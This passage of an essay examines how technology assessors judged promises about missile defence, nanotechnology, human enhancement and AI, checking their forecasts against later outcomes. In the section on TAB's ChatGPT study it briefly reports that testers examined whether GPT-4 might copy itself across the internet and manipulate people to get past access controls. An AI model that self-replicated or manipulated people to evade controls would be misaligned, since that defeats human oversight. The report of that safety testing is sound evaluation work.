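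Many Republicans also thought OTA was biased, and missile defence was their best-known example. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". Senator Ted Stevens, a member of OTA's board, had warned in 1984 that taking on such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

OTA's reports on missile defence were probably not the main reason Congress closed it. Seven years passed between the last of these reports and the closure, and the Congressional Research Service describes duplication as the central charge in the debate. The dispute over missile defence probably did lose OTA supporters it needed in 1995. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so many Republicans already saw it as the other party's office, even though its board was evenly divided between the parties. OTA was also small and had few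 voters behind it, so closing it was an easy way for Congress to show that it would cut its own budget.

No single body replaced OTA. Congress at first turned more often to the National Academies, but soon used them no more than before. In 2001 Congress gave its audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, up to $500,000 for a trial assessment. The office consulted 35 outside experts and reported in November 2002 on the use of fingerprints and other biometric data at the border. It had completed 16 technology assessments by 2019, when it created a larger science and technology unit and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

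People still campaign for OTA's return, as in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science*. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final budget didn't include the money. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board.

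## What did assessments of nanotechnology and human enhancement get right and wrong?

The Office of Technology Assessment knew what missile defence was supposed to do and who would try to defeat it. Nanotechnology was harder to assess because people used the word for two different things. One was a group of materials and devices with structures smaller than 100 nanometres, or a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. By 2003, manufacturers were already putting some of these in car tyres and sun cream. The other was a machine that the American engineer Eric Drexler had been describing since the 1980s but that nobody had built.

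Human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities beyond what health requires, became a political issue partly through the debate over nanotechnology. Several people assessed both.

### Assemblers, grey goo and a government programme

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described molecular assemblers that would put reactive molecules in place one at a time. They could build almost anything this way, including more assemblers. In one example, an assembler copies itself in 1,000 seconds and its copies do the same, so their number doubles 36 times in ten hours and passes 68 billion. Growth like this would make most products very cheap, but assemblers that escaped and fed on living things might destroy all life, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

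The US government drew on some of this excitement. Its brochure for the public, Amato's *Nanotechnology* (1999), was subtitled "Shaping the World Atom by Atom" and quoted the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley calling nanotechnology "the builder's final frontier". President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. The White House suggested that researchers might one day fit the contents of the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube, and Clinton said that some of the goals could take 20 years or more.

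Three months later Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published a warning in *Wired* magazine. He accepted much of what Drexler and Ray Kurzweil expected but found it frightening. He argued that people should give up research that led to self-replicating machines because, unlike a nuclear weapon, which explodes once, such machines could go on multiplying. Some supporters of nanotechnology now feared a moratorium.

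### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, so an assembler would need many "fingers" to control them all. The fingers would be too fat to fit, and atoms would stick to them.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange of letters between the two men. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need fingers to handle individual atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes control reactions without them, as do ribosomes, which build proteins in cells. Smalley then asked how an assembler based on enzymes could work without water, and how it could make materials that living things do not, such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that ribosomes only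 showed that molecular machines could build things, and that his own machines would work more like a factory, holding a reactive molecule and pressing it against the right spot.

Drexler later complained that many scientists had endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none would endorse Smalley's claim about water, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it is not a neutral source. The New Atlantis (2004) also said that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

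Neither Drexler nor Smalley won the debate outright. Smalley identified a serious gap, since nobody could show which reactions an assembler would use to make a wide range of products. But a missing design does not prove that an assembler is impossible, and a failure by critics to refute Drexler would not make his machine any more feasible.

An independent study might have helped. *Nanofuturismus* (Coenen, 2004) describes how an early version of a US law called for a feasibility study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term. The final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead, which chemists already knew to be possible. A lobbyist for the nanotechnology industry was pleased that politicians were not taking Drexler seriously. The National Research Council examined his ideas anyway in its 2006 review, and gave a better answer than either man had. It concluded that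 nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be, and recommended experiments to find out.

### What the German and British assessors concluded

The German parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, published a broad study of nanotechnology in 2003. In the summary, Paschen, Coenen and colleagues (*Nanotechnology*, 2003) separated Drexler's futurism from the shorter-term visions around the American programme. They reported that many scientists regarded self-replicating robots "with great scepticism", but added that it made little sense to criticise only the outsiders, because the official programme had also produced some very far-reaching visions.

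They also thought the American strategy of "hope and hype" was precarious. Extravagant promises could attract young scientists and keep politicians interested, but they could also lead to disappointment, and people who believed in the machines' enormous power might start to fear it.

Their most practical findings concerned tiny particles. Carbon nanotubes, which are long and very thin, might harm the lungs as asbestos fibres do. There was "virtually no knowledge" of how manufactured nanoparticles spread through the environment. Most evidence about inhaling them came from studies of other ultrafine particles, such as those in traffic fumes. Paschen and colleagues wanted much more research, partly because they thought ignorance about the risks could keep products off the market.

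The British government had asked for a study too. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that nanotechnology offered many benefits but called for immediate research into the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. Its working group found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines were possible. The report advised factories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous and regulators to treat them as new substances, even when the same chemical was already sold as larger particles.

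### What became of the particles and the assemblers

The warning about nanotubes was good judgement. Doctors already knew that long, durable fibres are dangerous because the body cannot easily clear them from the lungs. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long ones caused inflammation and scarring similar to those from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic, based on evidence from animals, but could not classify the others. The assessors were right about the mechanism, although the danger turned out to depend heavily on the particle's shape.

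Governments were slower to act than the assessors. The Royal Society had wanted several million pounds a year for safety research, but an official review in 2007 found that Britain had been spending about £600,000. Nanoparticles have not caused an epidemic of disease since then. That may be because they are mostly harmless, because factories took precautions, or because any diseases they cause, like those from asbestos, would take decades to appear.

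Paschen and colleagues also expected nanoparticles to protect drugs and carry them into cells. The mRNA vaccines against Covid work this way, using tiny particles of fat to enclose the genetic material. This success was partly luck, because the study listed dozens of applications and some of them were likely to work. Paschen and colleagues also repeated the hope that nanotubes would store hydrogen for vehicles, but the US Department of Energy gave up on pure nanotubes for this purpose in 2006. They expected a new component, the resonant tunnelling element, to be used in computer logic "in the near future", but manufacturers stayed with improved versions of ordinary transistors. The study had, however, correctly predicted that this older technology would remain the industry's mainstay.

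The assessors were hard on visions that sounded like science fiction and easier on modest industrial ones, some of which also failed. The White House's vision of storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube fared better than might have seemed likely. The text of the library's books probably comes to between 10 and 20 terabytes. One-terabyte memory cards went on sale in 2019, and about fifteen of them fit in a cube with sides of 1.5 centimetres. But engineers achieved this mostly by shrinking existing electronics, and the library's films and recordings would need far more space.

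Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s, which looks badly wrong with three years of the decade left. Sceptics had good reason to doubt that assemblers would arrive soon, because the necessary chemistry was missing.

But some critics dismissed too much. In 1981 Drexler proposed designing new proteins as a first step towards molecular machines. Designing proteins is now routine laboratory work, and David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for it. In 2017 David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecule with an arm that moves another molecule between two reactive sites and can make any of four products. It works in a liquid and is nothing like a factory, but it steers a reaction by controlling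 position. Assessors who asked only whether the complete assembler was plausible could easily miss plausible parts of the proposal.

Grunwald counts nanotechnology among the fields where even scenarios were hopeless, because early discussion swung between paradise and apocalypse. That is a fair description of the debate about molecular assemblers, but it doesn't fit nanoparticles, where toxicologists using ordinary methods gave useful advice years before any harm would have appeared. An assessor who decides that a whole field is too speculative for a study of consequences may overlook materials that people are already inhaling.

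### Better minds and bodies

In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation and Commerce Department held a workshop on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The editors of its report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), were Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, who hoped for a "new renaissance" and even for world peace and universal prosperity within the century. The report listed 20 benefits that might arrive within 10 to 20 years, so some of them can now be checked.

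| Benefit expected by about 2012 to 2022 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fast links between brains and machines transform factory work and driving | A small number of patients have implants, mostly in trials |
| Wearable sensors tell people about their health and about hazards around them | Watches that monitor the heart are common, but few detect pollutants |
| People anywhere get information at once, in a form that suits them | Largely true for anyone with a smartphone and an AI model |
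| Bodies become more durable and more resistant to ageing | No treatment has been shown to slow ageing in people generally |
| People control the genetics of humans, animals and crops | Doctors can edit genes to treat a few diseases, such as sickle cell disease |

The information technology came closest to the forecast, and the changes to healthy bodies were furthest from it.

In 2004, a European Commission expert group responded to the Americans. Nordmann wrote its report, and his later objection to "if and then" reasoning grew out of the same debate. The group wanted Europe to choose social goals first, such as better health or education, and then look for combinations of technologies that served them. It preferred engineering "for the mind", meaning tools and surroundings that help people think, to engineering "of the mind", meaning alterations to the brain.

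That preference has held up well. Since 2004, most people who have used new technology to get better at writing, translating or programming have used software on external devices. The group deserves credit for seeing that useful tools did not require surgery on healthy brains. It was also lucky, because it could not have known how capable AI models would become.

The European Parliament's assessment panel, STOA, published *Human Enhancement* in 2009. Coenen also led this study, with colleagues from ITAS and the Dutch Rathenau Institute. They defined enhancement as a change to the human body that improves performance, and divided such changes into three kinds by purpose: those that only restore or protect health, those that treat patients but leave them with more than ordinary abilities, and those with no medical purpose. An artificial leg that let a runner go faster than before the injury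 would be of the second kind. The researchers rejected both a general ban and a free market, and proposed a new European body to help judge enhancements case by case. The EU later paid for research on the ethics of enhancement but did not create the body.

The assessments' caution about "smart drugs" looks right. In a 2023 trial, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people stimulants or a placebo before a set of difficult puzzles. People on the drugs tried harder but worked less effectively. But the assessments' definition of enhancement covered only changes to the body, so it left out the AI software that would soon do more for people's mental performance than any pill.

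All three reports came before CRISPR, the cheap gene-editing method that researchers introduced in 2012. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. It would be unfair to blame an assessor in 2009 for not naming the method, but people who had called edited babies too remote to discuss had less than a decade to prepare.

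Brain–computer interfaces are the clearest example of a technology dismissed too early. Nordmann had criticised the forecast that patients might use one to communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. A team in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute with another patient. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160. These implants decode attempted speech, not private thoughts, and Nordmann's criticism of the extrapolation still holds. But the forecast he used as a warning came much closer to being right than most of the forecasts on the American list.

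### How accurate are technology forecasts in general?

Two cases cannot show how often such forecasts come true, but a few researchers have checked larger collections. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had judges check the list, and they found that slightly less than half had come true in time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50 per cent in every other field.

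The forecasts covered 33 years, but a hit rate near one half was still poor because the events were supposed to be very likely. If "very likely" meant 90 per cent and half the events happened, the average Brier score would be 0.41, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time.

Kurzweil's record is worse over a shorter period. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, asked volunteers to check 105 predictions for 2019 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They judged 24 per cent true or weakly true and 67 per cent false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. Some of the failed predictions about computers talking with people were only a few years early. These still count as wrong, but they matter less to someone planning for the next generation than to someone planning for next year.

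*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Quantitative methods were better than expert opinion at predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so these results don't support the common rule that technology always takes longer than people say.

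Forecasts about computing did unusually well in both Albright's study and this one. Albright attributed this to decades of steady trends in computing, which forecasters could extend. Forecasts about AI therefore have a better starting point than forecasts about assemblers had. These trends do not help much in predicting AI's effects on medicine or politics, where forecasts have a weaker record.

Judging a forecast also depends on definitions. American planners estimated around 2000 that products made with nanotechnology would be worth about $1 trillion in 2015. The consulting firm Lux Research later reported that sales had passed that figure early, but it counted the full price of any product with a nanotechnology component, however small the component's share. Paschen and colleagues had warned in 2003 that sales of components and sales of finished products differed greatly. Anyone scoring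 the forecast has to choose which to count.

### Did assessors make the visionaries more important?

Critics' more basic complaint, beyond inaccuracy, is that by studying Drexler and others like him, assessors may have given these visions attention they would not otherwise have had. Sand argues that technology assessment concentrated on the visions of a small group of well-off, highly educated men from rich countries. He draws on the historian Patrick McCray, who showed how Drexler and the space-colony advocate Gerard O'Neill set up their own institutes and found wealthy patrons. A vision's success may therefore depend less on its content than on the social standing of its promoter.

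The assessors themselves saw that discussing these visions could do harm. Paschen and colleagues admitted that criticising visions of horror might at first make them more popular, and could use up time and money that would be better spent on studying particles. Coenen added that even a sceptical feasibility study might backfire, because people who couldn't follow the details would notice only that scientists were discussing Drexler seriously.

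There is little sign that this happened among the public. Joy had a large audience before TAB began its study, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) introduced killer swarms of nanorobots to many more readers than a parliamentary report could. In a survey of the British public for the Royal Society's study in early 2004, only 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology. Coenen reports that fears about it had hardly affected public opinion. TAB's report discussed long-term visions in two of its ten chapters.

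The effect on researchers and politicians was probably larger. Nanotechnology led to new journals and helped to establish vision assessment as a method, so some scholars' careers came to depend on these visions. In May 2004 the two parties governing Germany asked for criticism of futuristic visions to become an important part of public information about nanotechnology. TAB had given similar advice. The parties might have asked for this anyway, but the advice can't have made the visions seem less important.

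Ignoring the visions would not have made them disappear, however. As Heil, Frey and colleagues explain in *Einleitung*, the idea of nanorobots, like other visions, could affect funding without anyone believing in it literally. Drexler complains that in the United States molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade". He is an interested party, but if he is right, the taboo delayed the experiments that could have settled the question. Studying an influential vision is reasonable as long as it doesn't crowd out everything else.

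Sand's remedy is to consider more kinds of future, including some that are not about technology. Opponents of Stuttgart 21, a German railway project, brought up to 100,000 people onto the streets and made the trees due to be felled a symbol of their protest. They had no grand vision of the coming century, yet they changed the region's politics. Sand suggests treating a simple wish for work or for trees as a vision too, one that ranks technology below other things.

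He acknowledges that workshops that train people to imagine high-tech futures may push them into a way of thinking they don't value. Some people would rather leave the subject to experts, and they have a right to do so. Imagining more futures also doesn't settle which one to choose, and people with more power will still find it easier to get the future they want.

Diversifying would have been useful in the nanotechnology case. A worker who handled nanotube powder every day would have wanted to know whether the dust was safe, despite having no vision of molecular abundance to offer. An assessor who started from that question in 2000 would have reached the most valuable finding in the debate without deciding who was right about assemblers.

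## What have official reviews of AI's promises concluded since 1966?

The first official review of an AI promise predates technology assessment and concerned machine translation. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules, and the team had picked the sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert of Georgetown said machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

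### The committee that tested machine translation

American defence and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet science, so the government spent some $20 million on machine translation over about a decade. In 1964 the agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs. Two of its seven members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation.

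The committee first asked whether there was a shortage of translators and found that the government had more than it could use. One federal translation service had about 4,000 translators under contract and gave work to about 300 in an average month.

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, then tested quality by having readers rate sentences from three human and three machine translations of Russian scientific texts. They rated how clear each sentence was, and then how much more they learned from the original. The human translations did better on both measures. People could correct the machine's output, but this defeated the purpose of using a machine. When Georgetown tried it after eight years of work, the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations.

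ALPAC reported in November 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It still recommended government funding for research on language and computers as a science, without a promise of quick results, and for tools such as automatic glossaries, which translators for the German army were already using.

Funders paid much more attention to the criticism than to the advice. American support for machine translation almost disappeared for about a decade, and in 1968 the researchers' professional association dropped "machine translation" from its name.

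### Lighthill's verdict on British AI

By 1970 some researchers were promising far more than translation. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The quotation appears in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), a report by the National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the Irish government.

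Britain's Science Research Council funded much of the country's academic AI research and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's opinion of it. Lighthill read the literature, wrote to researchers and completed his report in 1972. The council published it in 1973.

Lighthill divided the field by purpose. He approved of automation for practical tasks and of computer models of the brain, but criticized the work meant to connect them, above all the building of general-purpose robots. He wrote that nothing in AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Machine translation was his most notorious example, and he thought the best chess programs played only as well as a good amateur at an English county club.

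Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 30 possible actions at each step, looking two steps ahead means considering 900 sequences, and looking six steps ahead means considering 729 million. A program that works on a toy problem can therefore fail on a slightly larger one. He thought that programs overcame this only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the particular problem, so success in one area was little evidence of general intelligence. Some respected scientists had nevertheless told him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

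The council printed replies alongside the report, and the BBC filmed a debate between Lighthill and three defenders of AI. One of them, the American computer scientist John McCarthy, objected that Lighthill's scheme left out what most AI researchers thought they were doing, which was studying intelligence itself, apart from its uses and from brains. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start.

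British funding shrank, and only a few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex, kept substantial groups. People probably attribute too much of this to Lighthill. Edinburgh, the largest centre, was already split by personal quarrels, and the historian Jon Agar has shown that the council steered Lighthill before he wrote his supposedly independent report. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, a response to Japan's plans for advanced computers.

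### Were the two reviews right?

ALPAC and Lighthill were both right about the machines of their time. ALPAC had much better evidence because it measured translation quality, cost and demand, while Lighthill's report was one clever outsider's reading of the field.

ALPAC's statement about the future has also held up better than people remember. It concerned what anyone could predict in 1966, and nobody then could have predicted the methods that eventually worked. Around 1990, IBM researchers had a computer learn translation statistically from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament, which required far more text and computing power than existed in the 1960s. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and machine translation is now good enough for most everyday purposes.

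The committee made a subtler mistake by judging demand from the translations that agencies were already paying for, and it saw no shortage. Once translation became free and instant, people used it for menus, messages and foreign newspapers, which almost nobody would have paid someone to translate.

Lighthill's longer-term predictions were less accurate. He expected that over the following 25 years practical automation and brain research would each join neighbouring subjects, leaving little in between, but AI remained a field of its own. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of moves. Lighthill also considered general-purpose systems a mistaken goal, and they are now the industry's main product.

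The harm done by the cuts is hard to estimate. More money in 1975 would not have produced the data or the chips of 2015, but it might have kept more people working on methods that later mattered. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s and moved to the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain.

Neither review specified what evidence should lead funders to reconsider. A negative verdict on a young technology would do less damage if it included such evidence, for example a test score or a fall in the price of computing.

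### Ten weeks on ChatGPT

In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and first tested it on machine translation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 10 February 2023 the German parliament's research committee asked its technology assessment office, TAB, to examine ChatGPT, with a special focus on education, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023).

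The committee published the result on 21 April and questioned experts about it five days later. Albrecht (2023) writes in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* that he had no time to commission outside studies, so he read the literature, held two online workshops with other assessors, and used news and social media more than the office normally does. He stopped collecting information on 24 March, with a few exceptions. He aimed to identify good questions rather than policy options.

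The study covers how language models work, what they cost to train and who controls them. It then discusses possible uses in offices, medicine, journalism, law and public administration, with a longer chapter on schools, universities and research. It ends with data protection, copyright and the environment.

Albrecht was skeptical of OpenAI's motives, noting that its founders had wanted to create value for everyone rather than for shareholders, but that it had operated for profit since 2019. Microsoft invested about $1 billion that year and another $10 billion in January 2023. Some experts doubted that very large language models would pay for themselves, and suspected that the companies were really seeking technological supremacy or advertising their cloud services.

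AGI is missing from both this account of OpenAI's aims and the study's closing list of open questions, although OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* two weeks after the committee commissioned the study. Albrecht mentions in a footnote that testers had examined whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, might copy itself across the internet and manipulate people to get past access controls.

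Members of parliament learned a good deal about ChatGPT from the study, but very little about what its maker was trying to build. Albrecht treated hype as a distraction from more lasting questions, which is reasonable in a ten-week study for politicians worried about ChatGPT's effect on homework. But the Karlsruhe institute that runs the office had argued for two decades that visions of a technology's future deserve study in their own right.

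Many of the study's statements can now be checked.

| Statement in April 2023 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models will increasingly handle images and sound as well as text | Normal in leading models |
| Models will be linked to search engines, calculators and other software | Also normal, and the basis of AI agents |
| AI can speed up programming considerably but not take it over entirely | Right about the speed, but too cautious about how much of the work AI would do |
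| Using the models will probably become more expensive | The price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about 18 months, as NESC reports, though companies also sell dearer subscriptions |
| Making models still larger looks questionable, because the gains will not justify the resources | Wrong: larger models and new training methods brought very large gains |
| Models often state falsehoods convincingly | Still a problem, though better models do it less |

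The worst judgements were in the section on limits. Albrecht accurately reported failures such as ChatGPT telling researchers that 10 kilograms of iron weighed more than 10 kilograms of feathers. But he also repeated the view that language models cannot form abstractions, such as general laws about the things they describe, and one critic's opinion that only a new approach to AI, not extra effort, would stop them from making things up. Models have since done original mathematics, which is hard to do without abstraction.

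Like Lighthill, these critics had observed a real weakness and mistaken it for a permanent limit. Albrecht should have questioned their claims more, but he was more careful than they were. He also cited researchers who expected larger models to gain new abilities, and warned that the situation could change quickly because even experts had been surprised.

### Austria avoids the question and British peers embrace it

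The Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) monitors future topics for the Austrian parliament. Its paper on language models, *Ein nicht-englisches KI-Sprachmodell* (2024, updated November 2025), covers dependence on American and Chinese companies and whether Austria should help develop an alternative.

Language models break text into pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. By the paper's rule of thumb, an English word takes about 1.3 tokens and a German word about 1.8, so a German text with the same number of words costs almost 40 per cent more to process. The paper describes Apertus, an open Swiss model that includes Swiss German and Romansh, and suggests that parliament commission a full study of the advantages of a model of its own.

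The paper does not mention AGI. On the larger promises, the academy writes only that it remains to be seen whether the hype is justified. That was a safe remark in 2023, but it was inadequate three years after ChatGPT's release, particularly as the academy notes in the same paragraph that companies were already planning large redundancies and citing AI as the reason. A country deciding whether to build its own model needs some idea of how far ahead the leading models might be by the time its own is finished.

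Members of Britain's House of Lords went much further in a debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026, reproducing the official record). Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. He wanted the government to recognise it as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. He thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban, for helping him prepare the speech.

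Most of the evidence in the debate came from the developers. Peers cited the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed, and several quoted people at Anthropic. Baroness Cass reasoned, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". Fairfax said that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Amodei's original remark, in 2023, was about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which could include outcomes short of extinction.

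These peers rejected the developers' plans but adopted their picture of the future. The executives know their own systems, and inviting regulation is not an obvious way to sell a product. But the claim that a product could be more powerful than humanity also appeals to investors, so a parliament should want evidence about the risk from people who are not selling the product.

Baroness Bennett, the main sceptic, said that a growing number of experts doubted language models could reach human-level intelligence without at least a physical body. She named none of them and gave no argument, so her claim was no better supported than Fairfax's date of 2030. Her point about resilience was stronger. A power cut had just left 45,000 households in Berlin without electricity, and she asked what would happen to flood warnings that relied on AI in a similar emergency.

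Two contributions were closer to technology assessment. Viscount Camrose asked for an internationally agreed definition of AGI, because governments, companies and researchers use the term for very different things. Baroness Harding recalled the committee under Mary Warnock that examined human embryology between 1982 and 1984. Scientists could then keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, but the committee proposed a 14-day limit on research, which has lasted for 40 years. Harding wanted ethicists and social scientists to do similar work for AI and settle what AI ought to do. The comparison is encouraging, but a rule for embryos is easier to write because it can set the limit in days, and nobody can yet say exactly when an AI system becomes too capable.

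Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AGI was possible by 2030 and that nobody could be sure. Two weeks later another minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave much the same answer in writing, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He called AGI uncertain but said the possibility "must be taken seriously" and that the government was preparing for very rapid progress.

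This is a sensible position on plausibility. But while the government treated the developers' warnings as a possibility to investigate, it was already spending money on the economic benefits they promised. Leong described AI as a "driver of national renewal" and listed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI meant to secure access to their models. He also mentioned up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control, and about £500 million to support British AI companies.

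### Ireland checks the timelines

NESC's April 2026 report observes that people increasingly present AI as inevitable and indispensable. It examines the developers' forecasts instead of repeating or ignoring them.

NESC reports that company leaders suggest AGI could arrive between 2026 and 2035. It contrasts this with an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. When researchers were asked the same question a year earlier, the date was 2060. NESC also cites Minsky's failed forecast as a warning.

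The comparison overstates the developers' optimism because the two groups were answering different questions. Survey respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. OpenAI's definition of AGI is less demanding, since it covers most economically valuable work rather than every task. Someone could consistently expect AGI by OpenAI's definition in 2030 and machines that meet the survey's standard in 2047.

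Another of NESC's figures has a similar problem. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of participating researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. This is a serious objection to plans that rely only on building bigger models, but the developers have also changed their methods, for instance by training models to reason step by step. NESC itself reports that this brought substantial improvements in mathematics and programming.

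The report also describes an attempt to measure progress towards AGI by researchers led by Dan Hendrycks, who defined AGI as matching the versatility of a well-educated adult and scored models on ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, about 57 per cent. At that rate, the score would reach 100 per cent early in 2029, but two measurements are too few to support a date, as with Nordmann's brain–computer interface. The remaining points may also be harder to gain, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and still lack the long-term memory that the test requires.

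NESC is weaker where it relies on stock narratives about technology. It places generative AI in the "trough of disillusionment" of Gartner's hype cycle and calls this a familiar phase that often comes before maturity, but little evidence supports the cycle. It also claims a consensus that AGI would be a transformative turning point, even though earlier in the same chapter it cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" and would dispute this.

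NESC adopts four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rather than choosing one forecast. In these scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. NESC recommends that the government keep monitoring developments and revise its policies as evidence comes in, and that the public discuss which uses of AI to rule out. Grunwald recommends this approach when several futures are possible. NESC assesses the developers' claims about ability and timing better than the other national bodies do.

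### The international scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is one of two international efforts to give every government the same evidence. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The report is mainly about "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, so it can discuss existing models without deciding whether any of them counts as AGI. The first edition reported that some experts thought loss of control over AI was implausible and others thought it was likely.

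Bengio's group also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may act after the damage has happened. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that AI capabilities may improve in sudden jumps. The group treats the developers' warnings as hypotheses to test, so its work assesses part of the vision. It does not try to settle whether people should want the future the developers describe.

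The United Nations created its own AI panel in 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and its role is "scientific rather than regulatory", according to United Nations in India's *AI explained*. The panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The panel warned that AI was advancing far faster than governments' ability to regulate it, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

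António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had introduced the panel in February with the words "Less hype, less fear. More facts and evidence", according to SpaceDaily. Facts can correct exaggerated claims about what AI does or when it will improve, but they cannot settle who should own it or how fast a society should change. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", so the panel has to leave those parts of the developers' visions to others. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, came closer to addressing them at the launch when he said that the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, and that elsewhere the same technology can put people out of work and widen inequality.

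### Prepare for AGI, or treat it as marketing?

RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, have called on Europe to prepare for AGI. In September 2025, the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme took nearly the opposite position. The network, which Germany's research ministry set up in 2017, advises on AI and includes researchers from many fields.

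*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, published by the network Plattform Lernende Systeme, includes a table comparing what different groups mean by the term and what they gain from it. Companies stress performance and breadth of use, and their interests include attracting investment and gaining a market advantage. The network concludes that the companies' definitions are mostly driven by marketing. Researchers define AGI differently depending on their discipline, and the public often gets its idea of AGI from science fiction. The comparison is a small vision assessment, and none of the other official papers directly examines who benefits from the term.

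Three members of the network add their own views. Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist, writes that larger models alone will not lead to AGI and that researchers should combine deep learning with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules. Jessica Heesen, who works on ethics, considers superintelligence only an interesting thought experiment. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn thinks it unlikely that a superintelligence will want to destroy humanity, and worries more about AI's unpredictability and the power it gives to a few people.

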